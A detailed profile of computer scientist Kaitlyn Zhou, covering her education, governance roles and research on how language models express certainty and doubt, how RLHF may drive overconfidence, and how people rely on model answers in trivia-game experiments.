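# Kaitlyn Zhou: Career and Research on Language Models, Uncertainty and Reliance

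## Who is Kaitlyn Zhou, and what has the career been so far?

Kaitlyn Zhou is a computer scientist who studies how people use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zhou completed a doctorate at Stanford University in 2025 and that year accepted an assistant professorship in information science at Cornell University, with a planned start in August 2026. On a Stanford home page, Zhou describes the research subject as "how generated language shapes human decision-making, reliance, and trust". Zhou's best-known papers, which appeared between 2023 and 2025, are about whether how sure a model sounds matches how often it is right, and whether people act on its answers regardless.

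### Epistemic markers, calibration and reliance

An epistemic marker is a phrase that shows how sure a speaker is or where the information comes from. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Canada, which is Ottawa, and it replies "I'm certain it's Toronto". The words "I'm certain it's" are a strengthener, a marker that expresses certainty. "Maybe it's Toronto" contains a weakener, or hedge, while "The answer is Toronto" is a plain statement with no marker.

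Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Even a well-calibrated model is sometimes wrong, so testing calibration requires collecting many replies that begin "I'm certain" and counting the correct ones. If 98 in 100 are correct, the phrase means roughly what listeners take it to mean. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. When confidence is expressed in words, as it is here, the match is called linguistic calibration.

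Reliance is what the user does next, such as writing "Toronto" on a quiz sheet without looking it up. Unlike trust, which is a state of mind, reliance is an observable act. A person who distrusts a chatbot may still use its answer because checking takes time. Relying on a wrong answer is overreliance, and even a well-calibrated model could lead to it if readers ignore words like "maybe".

### The University of Washington and the study of rumours

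Zhou's CV lists two bachelor's degrees from the University of Washington in 2018, one in computer science and one in human centered design and engineering, and a master's degree in computer science in 2019. The university's computer science school reported that Zhou worked as an undergraduate with the computer scientist Linda Shapiro on recognising facial expressions for animated characters, and with Kate Starbird, who studies how rumours spread online during emergencies (Allen School, 2018). The CV lists Starbird as Zhou's adviser at Washington.

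The first paper from that collaboration is also the one closest in subject to Zhou's later work. *Could This Be True?* (Starbird, Spiro et al., 2016) examined how people on Twitter express doubt about rumours. Zhou, then a second-year university student, was the fourth of six authors. The study covered six rumours, three from the Boston Marathon bombings of April 2013 and three from the siege of a Sydney café in December 2014. The Boston rumours were that a man had been about to propose to a runner who was injured or killed in the bombings, that US government agents had staged the attack, and that a missing university student was one of the bombers. The Sydney rumours were that a radio host had spoken to a hostage, that police were raiding homes in a largely Muslim suburb, and that the gunman wore an explosive device. Only the rumour about the radio host turned out to be true.

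The six rumours together accounted for about 41,000 tweets. Three trained coders read every distinct tweet and judged separately whether it affirmed or denied the rumour and whether its text suggested that the truth was still unsettled. These needed separate judgements because a person can spread a rumour and doubt it in the same sentence. Members of the same group had earlier put hedges, questions and corrections in a single list of categories, and coders had found it hard to agree on the uncertain ones.

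The coders then sorted the doubtful tweets by the kind of doubt. One large class was "shielding", which protects writers from having said something false. They can point to a source ("Boston Police said", "apparently") or mark the claim as unsure ("I think", "unconfirmed"). The idea came from a 1982 study of how physicians hedge when discussing patients with one another. The other class, "milling", included speculation, questions and challenges to a source. The term is an older sociological one for the talk through which a crowd tries to work out what is going on. A tweet could belong to both classes. Shields are essentially epistemic markers, since they show either how sure a writer is or where the claim came from.

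For most of the six rumours, tweets expressing doubt appeared before denials. The clearest case is the false accusation against the student. Among the first 780 tweets about it, 529 expressed uncertainty and only 18 were denials. At 2:50 a.m., one user wrote without hedging that the police scanner had named the student as a suspect. Twelve minutes later the rumour was spreading at 653 tweets a minute, and only 13% of the tweets after the scanner post expressed any doubt. Starbird and colleagues suggested that software might detect rumours earlier from expressed uncertainty than from corrections, though they did not build such a system.

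They also found that about a third of the doubtful tweets were leading questions, which suggest an answer. Nearly three quarters of these were also shields. The team hypothesized that a question lets people share a claim and avoid blame if it proves false. This may well be right, but the team inferred motives from the text of tweets and did not ask people why they had phrased them that way.

Doubt was also a poor guide to truth in the paper's data. Only 2% of tweets about the invented marriage proposal expressed uncertainty, compared with 23% of tweets about the radio host, whose claim was true. A detector that looks for doubt might therefore find a rumour without showing whether to believe it, and it would have had few doubtful tweets to detect in the case of the proposal. Six hand-picked rumours from two emergencies also cannot show how often doubt comes first in general. The Boston data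 are incomplete because Twitter capped the stream at several points, and the team estimated that the proposal rumour was at first about twice as large as their collection recorded.

Zhou has not published an account that traces the work on language models to this paper, though both concern small phrases such as "I think". The research summary on Zhou's home page begins with overconfident models and omits the rumour studies. Those studies continued for some years. Zhou wrote a 2017 paper on how crowds process information in a crisis with Peter Krafft, Isabelle Edwards, Starbird and Emma Spiro, and a 2018 paper on organised influence campaigns with Tom Wilson and Starbird. *Spotlight Tweets*, a study with Wilson, Starbird and Spiro of where attention goes during crises, followed in 2023, when Zhou had been at Stanford for about four years.

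### Student government and the Board of Regents

Zhou also spent much of this period on university governance. In May 2016 students elected Zhou to the board of their association as director of university affairs, on a platform of accessibility and affordability, according to UW CSE (2016), the department that later became the Allen School. The post lasted a year. According to the Allen School, the organisation Zhou directed had 60 employees and an operating budget of more than $1 million. Zhou also became founding chair of the school's Student Advisory Council, which gathered undergraduates' concerns and ran forums on accessibility and diversity in engineering.

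Zhou took the school's first undergraduate course in data visualization and, with classmates, made an interactive article on housing discrimination and school segregation in Seattle. The following autumn Zhou returned to the course as a teaching assistant. Zhou also interned as a software engineer at the financial data company Bloomberg during these years. In 2018 the College of Engineering gave Zhou its Dean's Medal for Academic Excellence, which goes to two students a year.

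Governor Jay Inslee then appointed Zhou student regent for 2018-2019. Under state law, the student government nominates three to five candidates and the governor chooses among them. The regents govern the university and, according to Zhou's CV, were responsible for three campuses, four hospitals and an $8 billion operating budget. One of the ten regents was a student, who served for one year rather than six and took no part in decisions on hiring or discipline, according to a Washington State Senate bill summary.

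### Stanford, the internships and the collaborators

In 2019 Zhou interned in product management and data science at Docugami, a Seattle start-up of eight people. Zhou led the design of the main product, studied its users and ran experiments in natural language processing. That same year Zhou began a doctorate at Stanford under Dan Jurafsky, a computational linguist. A Stanford Graduate Fellowship covered tuition and a stipend until 2022.

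Zhou's early Stanford papers covered topics other than confidence. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021) is about how to score machine-learning systems when people disagree about the right answer. Zhou wrote it with Mitchell Gordon, the first author, and Kayur Patel, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Michael Bernstein. In 2022, Zhou and Kawin Ethayarajh wrote two papers in Jurafsky's group on how models represent the meanings of words, one of them also with Dallas Card.

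Zhou interned at Microsoft Research Montréal in the summer of 2021, on a team that works on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Alexandra Olteanu and Su Lin Blodgett hosted the internship, and Zhou's CV lists Adam Trischler and Hal Daumé III as further mentors. Zhou wrote a 2022 paper with all four and Kaheer Suleman on how practitioners evaluate machine-written text.

Hashimoto was again a co-author, with Jurafsky, on *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), which tested how epistemic markers in a question to a model affect its answers. That summer Zhou went to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to study the markers that models produce themselves. Zhou's mentors there were Maarten Sap, Jena Hwang and Xiang Ren, who had been a visiting student in Jurafsky's group in 2017. Zhou wrote *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) with all three mentors. Nouha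 Dziri and Jurafsky joined them for *Rel-A.I.* (2025), which studied when people rely on a model's answers and was a runner-up for best paper at its conference.

Zhou's CV lists an $85,000 research grant from IBM for work on the safety risks of overconfident language models and a $20,000 grant from Microsoft for work on expressions of uncertainty in several languages. In October 2025 Neil Rathi, whom Zhou had mentored during Rathi's undergraduate years at Stanford, presented their joint paper on overconfidence across languages. Several other students on the CV's mentoring list also became co-authors. Sarah Chen worked on a 2025 paper about word similarity, and Bolu Aminu, Caeley Woo and Michael Brockman worked on *Attention to Non-Adopters*, a paper about people who do not use chatbots.

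After founding a student advisory council at Washington, Zhou founded another at Stanford for doctoral students in computer science and chaired it from 2020 to 2022. Zhou also sat on the engineering dean's first advisory council and the department's diversity committee, and helped write a 2021 survey of conditions for doctoral students. Zhou's teaching included assisting Diyi Yang with a course on language processing for the social sciences.

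### The dissertation

The dissertation, *Broadening AI Access Through Human-Centered Natural Language Interfaces*, gives most of the later research a common framing. In it, Zhou (2025) argues that the safe design of language models "is not only a technical problem" and must account for human factors. Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, lists it as a Stanford work available through the dissertation database ProQuest.

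The first of its three parts covers how models communicate risk and their own limits. Zhou finds that they struggle both to interpret expressions of certainty and to produce them correctly. In the second part, she proposes evaluating models by how people act in response to their language, rather than by the quality of the language itself. In the third, she argues that research on language processing has overlooked the needs of many possible users and should take up new tasks to serve them.

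Zhou's home page divides the research in much the same way, listing the 2023 and 2024 papers under the first line of work and *Rel-A.I.* under the second. It lists no paper under the third, although *Attention to Non-Adopters* plainly belongs there. The first two lines concern whether people reading a chatbot's answer will be misled, while the third concerns people who have no such answer in front of them. The dissertation seems to take its title from this third line.

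### Together AI and Cornell

In June 2025, Zhou posted on the social network Bluesky about graduating. The page for Jurafsky's group at Stanford also gives 2025 as the year of the doctorate. Zhou's Bluesky profile lists a job as a researcher at Together AI, a company that provides computing for open AI models, but gives no dates or duties. Two other former members of Jurafsky's group, Federico Bianchi and Martijn Bartelds, also went to work there. Bianchi and Zhou are co-authors on a 2026 paper about whether models follow instructions while they reason.

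Sources give different dates for Zhou's start at Cornell. In April 2025 Zhou announced a start in August 2026, but on 8 September 2025 Cornell Bowers, the university's college of computing and information science, welcomed five new faculty members "this semester" and named Zhou as one of them. The later date has better support. Zhou's profile still read "Incoming Assistant Professor" after a November 2025 post inviting applications from doctoral students in computer science or information science. The list of former members at Stanford, updated in 2026 to record Bartelds's departure, also describes Zhou as "incoming". Perhaps the college welcomed the year's recruits together, including one who would arrive later. All of these sources either describe the move as upcoming or predate August 2026, so they establish the appointment and its planned date but cannot confirm that Zhou has taken up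 the post.

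## How do language models handle words of certainty and doubt?

Zhou's first study of words of certainty and doubt looked at their use in a model's input. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) put fifty short phrases in front of the answers to trivia questions and counted how often a model then answered correctly.

### Markers in the prompt

A language model continues a text. Given "What is the capital of France?" and a cue for the answer, it should continue with "Paris". Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto added a phrase after the cue, such as "I'm certain it's", for the model to complete. They counted the reply as correct if "Paris" appeared within the next ten tokens (words or word fragments). They then repeated the question with the other phrases on their list, including "Maybe it's" and "Wikipedia says it's".

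The team drew 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and an archive of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, plus 53 from a dataset on capital cities. They kept only questions with common one-word answers, which a model was likely to know. The phrases came partly from crowd workers and partly from the linguistic literature. One source was a 1982 study of physicians' hedging, which was also the basis for the "shielding" category in Zhou's undergraduate paper on rumours. The final list had 31 weakeners, 18 strengtheners and the neutral "It's".

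The main model, OpenAI's GPT-3, averaged 47% correct after phrases expressing doubt (weakeners) and 40% after phrases expressing certainty (strengtheners). On TriviaQA, it got 56% correct with "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% with "I'm certain it's". One might expect the phrases to make no difference, or expect confident phrases to draw out better answers because confident writers are more often right.

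Factive verbs, which presuppose that what follows is true, caused most of the drop in accuracy. "He realizes Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong because people can only realize things that are true, whereas "he believes" would be fine. GPT-3 averaged 35% accuracy after phrases with factive verbs and 47% after other phrases. On the capital cities questions, "We realize it's" lowered accuracy to 14%, though many other phrases left it at 100%.

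Zhou and colleagues classed 11 of the 18 strengtheners as factive, so the list cannot cleanly separate the effect of sounding certain from the effect of presupposing the answer. Some strengtheners without a factive verb did well. "I am 100% sure it's", for example, ranked ninth when the team pooled results from all its models and datasets. The six best phrases in that ranking all cited Wikipedia or the internet, and five counted as weakeners. Naming a source and avoiding factive verbs may therefore explain more of the result than doubt does. Expressing doubt also did not usually improve on asking the question with no added phrase. The question alone scored 63% on TriviaQA, where only "Online says it's" did better, and no phrase did better on the *Jeopardy!* questions.

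The pattern was weaker in GPT-4, the strongest model tested, which averaged 82% accuracy after weakeners and 79% after strengtheners. Factive verbs lowered its accuracy by five points, compared with twelve for GPT-3. The smallest of the six models, which rarely answered correctly, did slightly better after strengtheners than after weakeners.

Zhou and colleagues also tested phrases that included numbers. "I'm 90% sure it's" led to correct answers on 57% of TriviaQA questions, from a sample of 50. Accuracy usually peaked when the stated figure was between 70% and 90% and fell at 100%. They call this poor calibration, though they note that it differs from the usual kind. The experimenters chose the 90% figure, so it was not the model's own estimate. A model that knew every capital would also score 100% on questions about capitals after "I'm 10% sure it's", and that mismatch would not be a fault.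 The test does show that confident wording in a prompt is not a dependable way to get correct answers.

### Where the effect might come from

Zhou and colleagues first ruled out some simpler explanations. Accuracy had almost no correlation with how unusual a phrase was. Weakeners also did not make GPT-3 more confident in the right answer. On three of the four datasets, it gave correct answers slightly less probability after a weakener and spread the rest more evenly over the alternatives.

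They then looked at how people use such phrases in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. In the part that comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, phrases of certainty were more common in questions and phrases of doubt were more common in answers. If a model has learned that "I know" tends to come from someone asking a question and "I think" from someone answering one, a confident prompt might make it less likely to produce the kind of text that contains answers.

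The paper's appendix lists the counts phrase by phrase, and for certainty almost the entire difference comes from "I know":

| Occurrences per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases of certainty | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| The other six | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| All phrases of doubt | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| The other four | 60.1 | 133.5 |

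Without "I know", phrases of certainty are equally common in questions and answers, and "It must be" is nearly twice as common in answers. The imbalance for phrases of doubt remains even without "I think". So the counts fit the good results for weakeners better than the bad results for strengtheners, which were surprising and needed explaining.

Even a clear imbalance would show only a correlation, because the team did not change the training text and retrain a model to see whether the effect went away. OpenAI also did not train GPT-3 on the Pile. In addition, people use these phrases for several purposes. In a hand-coded sample of 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, 34 were admissions of ignorance or appeals to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Zhou and colleagues therefore present imitation of human habits as a possible explanation.

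### The markers that models produce

An appendix to the same paper describes a first attempt to make GPT-3 use markers itself. After 50 examples, its answers were correct less often with a weakener (74%) than without one (83%), as intended. Accuracy was about 79% with or without a strengthener.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested deployed models on a much larger scale. They asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They put each question to each model in 49 wordings, for a total of 125,244 queries. One wording only asked the question, eight also asked the model to explain its reasoning, 24 asked it to indicate how certain it was, and 16 asked for both. The team then built search patterns for 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners, checking samples by hand until the patterns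 were right more than 90% of the time.

When the prompt only asked the question, 5% of answers contained a marker of certainty or doubt according to the paper's text, or 6% according to its table. Asking for reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking about certainty raised it to 65%. Without these requests, the models nearly always gave plain statements, which users in the paper's other experiments treated as confident.

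When the models did use markers, they expressed certainty more often than doubt. Across all the prompts except the bare one, 20% of answers had a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Many of the rest presumably had moderate markers such as "I'm fairly sure", which the team classed separately. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners. Claude 2 used the two more evenly, and the smallest Llama 2 model and Claude Instant used more weakeners.

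The study's best-known figure is the overconfidence rate of 47%, the share of answers with a strengthener that were wrong. Answers with a weakener were wrong 68% of the time, and guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so the markers gave some indication of accuracy, but far less than a phrase like "I'm certain" suggests.

It is harder to judge how much of the 47% error rate reflects the models' default behaviour, because eight of the prompts asked only for certainty, for example "Using expressions of certainty, explain your thought process step by step". A model that follows such a prompt will sound sure even when its answer is a guess. Eight matching prompts asked for doubt, which balances the count of markers but does not remove the prompted strengtheners from the error rate. The 24 prompts that asked neutrally for a level of certainty are better evidence, and the answers to them clearly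 leaned towards certainty, with strengtheners in 24% and weakeners in 15%. The 47% also combines results from GPT-4 and much weaker models, so it is not the error rate of any single chatbot.

### Does training on human preferences cause it?

Zhou and colleagues trace the overconfidence to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A company starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and usually fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The company uses their choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. Finally, the company adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Any quirk in people's choices can pass into the scores and from there into the chatbot.

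*Relying on the Unreliable* looks for such a quirk at three points in this process, starting with the models themselves. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more weakeners than strengtheners, as did a GPT-3 version with fine-tuning but no RLHF. The versions with RLHF used more strengtheners, except for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which still used more weakeners in the main test. Only the GPT-3 family has a model at each stage, which separates the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning, but OpenAI may have changed other things between releases. The Llama 2 comparison is between a base model and one that has had both fine-tuning and RLHF.

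The second piece of evidence comes from a public reward model built by the OpenAssistant project. The team gave it questions about capital cities with replies phrased in 30 different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners -1.86. Reward scores have no natural unit, but in the standard method each additional point multiplies the predicted odds that people will prefer an answer by about 2.7. By that measure, the predicted odds are about 14 to 1 for a strengthener over a weakener, and about 25 to 1 for a plain statement over a strengthener. The penalty for using any marker at all is therefore larger than the further penalty for expressing doubt. This fits very well with the near absence of markers in ordinary answers, and somewhat less directly with the lean towards certainty. None of the nine chatbots is known to have learned from this reward model, and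 the paper leaves it unclear whether the replies named a city or stopped at the marker.

Finally, the team searched four preference datasets used to train that reward model. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72% and 2.95%. If hardly any pair had the same type in both texts, annotators preferred the text with a weakener about 47% of the time and the text with a strengthener about 48% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also found that annotators chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They conclude that annotators dislike doubt but do not especially like certainty. This is narrower than the common claim, made for instance in *The Polite Liar* (2025), that raters reward confidence.

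A difference of half a percentage point can be statistically significant in a large dataset and still have many causes. People may reject a hedged answer because it is vague, evasive or wrong, and the team did not compare texts that differed only in the marker. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so its preferences may not directly reflect those of human raters. Training can magnify a small preference because it keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores best. But 47 wins in 100 is a small preference compared with a gap of nearly six points between plain statements and weakeners, and the reward model may have learned something else, such as to give low scores to replies that contain no answer.

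Together, the three tests suggest that RLHF is a plausible cause but don't establish the mechanism. A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, once on preference data with the bias against weakeners and once on data without it, and compare the markers in the two models' answers.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to an experiment, though it measures confidence differently. It compares three ways of training one small model, Qwen3-4B, on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning left the model's confidence well calibrated, but reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made calibration worse. The rejected answers in the DPO runs were random wrong labels or empty strings, so this kind of training can produce overconfidence without the bias against hedging that Zhou and colleagues found in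 human annotators.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their trained counterparts on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common after training. Near-certain correct answers also increased, but by much less. In Mistral-7B, the share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 25%. Part of the rise in near-certain errors came from the chat format people normally use to query trained models, but in three pairs tested without it, these errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base model. The paper also followed one Llama model through successive training stages. Fine-tuning had already narrowed the model's range of likely answers before preference training widened the top answer's lead, so RLHF may not be the only cause of the increase.

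Both studies measure probabilities inside the model, which users never see and which may not match what the model says. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that trained models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their internal probabilities.

### Newer models and attempts at a remedy

For the 2024 paper, the team queried nine models between June and November 2023. Researchers now often treat the paper's result as settled; *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) cites it for the "consolidated finding" that language models tend to be overconfident. The recent evidence on markers mostly concerns a related problem, whether a model's words match its internal confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona et al., 2024) found that they match poorly.

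The broadest newer test, Liu and Cohan's *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), covers 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they ask it the same question several more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the first. If three in ten do, the confidence is 0.7. They then average the confidence of every sentence in which a model writes "I think" to find the level of confidence the phrase signals for that model. A model could use the phrase differently from people and still be informative if it used it consistently.

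The models mostly did not use markers, or words of certainty and doubt, with a consistent meaning. For GPT-5, the meaning of a marker learned on one part of a dataset was off by 0.11 on average in the rest of it, and by 0.26 on a different dataset. Different markers also tended to stand for similar levels of confidence. Most models seemed to rank their markers in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When unhedged sentences were left out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

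These newer models' words of certainty and doubt are still unreliable. Liu and Cohan did not count how often confident answers were wrong, so their results cannot show whether the 47% figure has changed. Newer models answer more questions correctly, which could lower the figure even if they use markers the same way.

Training can make a model's confidence better match its accuracy when that is the aim. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports training a model to give a numerical confidence estimate after its reasoning. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 35% to 36%. Huang and colleagues instead changed DPO so that it stops increasing a preferred answer's lead once that lead reaches a limit. In Mistral-7B, this removed up to 35% of the near-certain errors that ordinary DPO left. Fixes applied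 after training, such as cautious prompts or asking the model to check itself, removed at most about 8% when required to keep nearly all the correct answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) offers the remedy closest to Zhou's concern with words. In the first of two stages, the model attaches a confidence score to each sentence and earns a reward when the score matches how consistent its answers are across repeated attempts. It also predicts how well its scores will match. Among answers with better-than-average scores, training gives more weight to those where this prediction was accurate. In the second stage, another model rewrites the text, replacing each score with a suitable hedge. Liu and colleagues report that this method beat standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. They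 also report that human judges preferred its hedges to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

This method teaches a model to report how consistent its answers are, with separate rewards for being correct and for matching confidence to accuracy. But when Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that a trained model had got wrong with near certainty, the same false answer recurred for 68% of the errors. A model that said "I'm certain" in those cases would accurately describe its own state but still mislead its user.

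## When do people rely on what a language model tells them?

An overconfident chatbot misleads people only if they act on its answers. Zhou and colleagues tested whether people do so with a trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper that also surveyed nine models. Players were shown a question such as "What is the capital of Palau?" and chose between relying on the answer from an AI agent called Marvin and looking it up later. The questions were the hardest in an online quiz on capital cities, so most players had little besides Marvin's wording to help them decide.

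### The Marvin experiments

In the simplest version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...". They relied on Marvin 89% of the time after a strengthener, 86% after a plain statement such as "The answer is (A)", and about 10% after a weakener. People therefore seem to treat an answer with no marker as a confident one, and most chatbot answers have no marker without special prompting. After moderate markers, some people relied on Marvin and others didn't.

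Three new groups of 25 players then played 50 rounds each. They saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each decision whether it had been right. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would also finish on zero.

With one group, Marvin used strengtheners only for correct answers and weakeners only for wrong ones, and players made the right decision 97% of the time. With another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds ("I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville") and used markers perfectly in the remaining 30. Players averaged 76% in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones, when they could have scored perfectly by following Marvin's markers. With the last group, Marvin was underconfident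 and used weakeners for five correct answers in the first 20 rounds. Players averaged 66% in those rounds and 98% afterward.

Early overconfidence thus did lasting damage, at least over 50 rounds, while early underconfidence did not. Zhou and colleagues found some of this damage unexpected: players who had met the overconfident Marvin relied on weakeners 9% of the time, compared with 3% in what the paper calls the control setting. The paper's table, however, puts the control figure at nearly 10%, so the 3% probably comes from the group with the well-calibrated Marvin.

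If the 9% rate held in the last 30 rounds, when about half of Marvin's answers were wrong, relying on weakeners would explain roughly a third of players' mistakes in those rounds. The rest would come from players choosing not to use correct, confident answers. On this estimate, the main lasting effect of overconfidence was that players relied on Marvin too little.

The groups were small, and all the players lived in the United States. They knew their pay did not depend on their scores. The team dropped the worst-performing 20% of participants to remove people who were not trying. This may also have removed some who were trying but read the markers differently, which would make the remaining players look more responsive to Marvin's wording than people in general.

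### Does "overreliance" fit?

During the first 20 rounds with the overconfident Marvin, 66% of the answers with strengtheners were correct, and players relied on 81% of them. They also relied on 73% of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance and say that players lost more points than necessary because of it.

The scoring rule suggests, however, that a player who could not tell Marvin's correct confident answers from the wrong ones should have relied on all of them. Relying earns one point if Marvin is right and loses one if Marvin is wrong, so if *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, the expected score is 2*p* - 1. At 66%, that is 0.32 points per question (a calculation not in the paper), while looking the answer up gives zero.

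The published figures also allow an estimate of the players' score. Five wrong answers and an accuracy of 66% imply that those rounds had about 15 answers with strengtheners, ten of them correct. Players must then have relied on about 85% of the correct answers and 73% of the wrong ones, for a total of about 4.9 points. They would have earned five by relying on every answer. Turning down some wrong answers gained them nothing overall because they also turned down correct ones.

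In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the loss caused by relying too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. They use a rational decision-maker as the benchmark. In the early rounds, Marvin's players lost points almost entirely because they could not tell which confident answers were wrong.

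Whether the players overrelied depends on the definition. If overrelying means using answers that turn out to be wrong, they did, but so does anyone who uses an imperfect source. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues say in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* that people overrely when they trust AI advice but would decide better on their own. Few players could have named the capital of Palau unaided, so most would not meet that definition. The term "appropriate reliance", which Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) use in the subtitle of *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also covers the opposite mistake of refusing correct answers, as Marvin's players did.

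Outside the game, however, people can usually find the right answer by looking it up. Suppose that a right answer earns one point either way, a wrong one loses a point, and looking it up always works but takes time and effort worth *c* points. Relying is then better only when 2*p* - 1 is greater than 1 - *c*. If the effort of checking is worth a tenth of a point, the source must be right more than 95% of the time. At Marvin's 66%, relying makes sense only if that effort is worth more than 0.68 points, over two thirds of the value of a right answer. That could be true for a pub quiz but is unlikely to be for a drug dose. The worry about overreliance is therefore reasonable for many real uses, even though the game's scoring rewarded relying.

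### Rel-A.I.: the same words in different settings

A developer could calibrate a model so that its answers were right 75% of the time when it said "I'm pretty sure" and still not know how many users would act on the phrase. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) propose measuring directly how many users do, and report nine user studies with 450 participants. An earlier preprint of the paper (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results for three experiments with 50 participants each.

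The method extends the Marvin game. Each person plays with several agents in one sitting, so the method can compare how the same person treats the same phrase from different agents. The phrases come from the earlier survey of deployed models. Players see only the opening of each reply, not the answer, so the method measures reliance but cannot show whether people would have spotted a mistake. Afterwards, players rate how warm, competent and humanlike each agent seemed and say whether they would work with it again.

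One experiment in the preprint varied the other phrases an agent used alongside moderate markers. A confident agent also used strengtheners, while an unconfident one also used weakeners. Players relied on the moderate markers 52% of the time with the confident agent and 57% with the unconfident one. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the gap was 20%. The phrase presumably sounds weak next to "I'm certain" and strong next to "maybe". Yet players rated the unconfident agent as less competent, at 2.5 out of 5 compared with 3.4.

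Another experiment varied the subject of the questions. Players relied on moderate markers 58% to 60% of the time in college mathematics and abstract algebra, and 50% to 53% of the time in philosophy, world religion and law. The published abstract reports a 10% increase for questions involving calculation. The preprint suggests that people may still think of computers as calculators, although a language model does not work like one. The experiment did not test that explanation, and players may also have felt less able to check an algebra answer themselves.

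The result about greetings needs the most care. According to the published abstract, polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" make people see a model as more competent and, in turn, rely on it 30% more. The preprint's figures for greetings are much smaller. The preprint does include a gap of about 30 points, but that gap is between players who differed in how warm they found an agent. Reliance rose from 35% at the lowest warmth ratings to 64% at the highest.

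In the preprint's experiment on warmth, an agent named Gordon gave no greetings, and one named Marvin opened half its replies with "I'm happy to help!". Reliance on replies with moderate markers was 49% for Gordon and 53% for Marvin, and 57% for Marvin's replies that contained the greeting. For replies with weakeners, reliance was slightly lower with Marvin. The greeting raised the agent's average warmth rating from 2.7 to 3.5, but its competence rating only went from 3.05 to 3.07, so the greeting probably didn't affect reliance by changing how competent the agent seemed.

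Players relied more on agents they rated as competent. In the preprint's analysis, perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance, compared with 7% for warmth and 6% for humanlikeness. But players gave their ratings after the game, and people inclined to rely on an agent may rate it more highly. The larger set of studies in the published version may have found a stronger effect of greetings, but comparing players who find an agent warm with players who do not cannot show how much a greeting adds to reliance.

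Experiments by other researchers support the link between reliance and competence more than the link between reliance and friendliness. Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and Hao (2026) studied people choosing an AI collaborator and found that perceived intellectual ability, rather than perceived social ability, predicted greater reliance. In trivia experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend*, people who rated an agent as more humanlike were less likely to change their answers after seeing its response. Scott-Sharoni had expected the opposite. The difference in tasks could matter, because Scott-Sharoni's participants had already given their own answers, while players in *Rel-A.I.* had none to defend.

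### Reliance in other languages

All of these games were in English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested three models on 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers, half certain and half uncertain, to get the models to use markers of certainty or uncertainty. Native or advanced speakers judged how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded. The team trained classifiers on those judgements to label the answers of two Llama models.

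GPT-4o's overconfidence rate averaged 15.22% across the five languages, compared with 39% and 49% for the Llama models. Its rate in English was 11%, far below the 47% average in the earlier nine-model survey, though the prompts also differed. Greater accuracy explains much of GPT-4o's low rate. It answered 81% of the English questions correctly overall, so its answers with strengtheners were only somewhat more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

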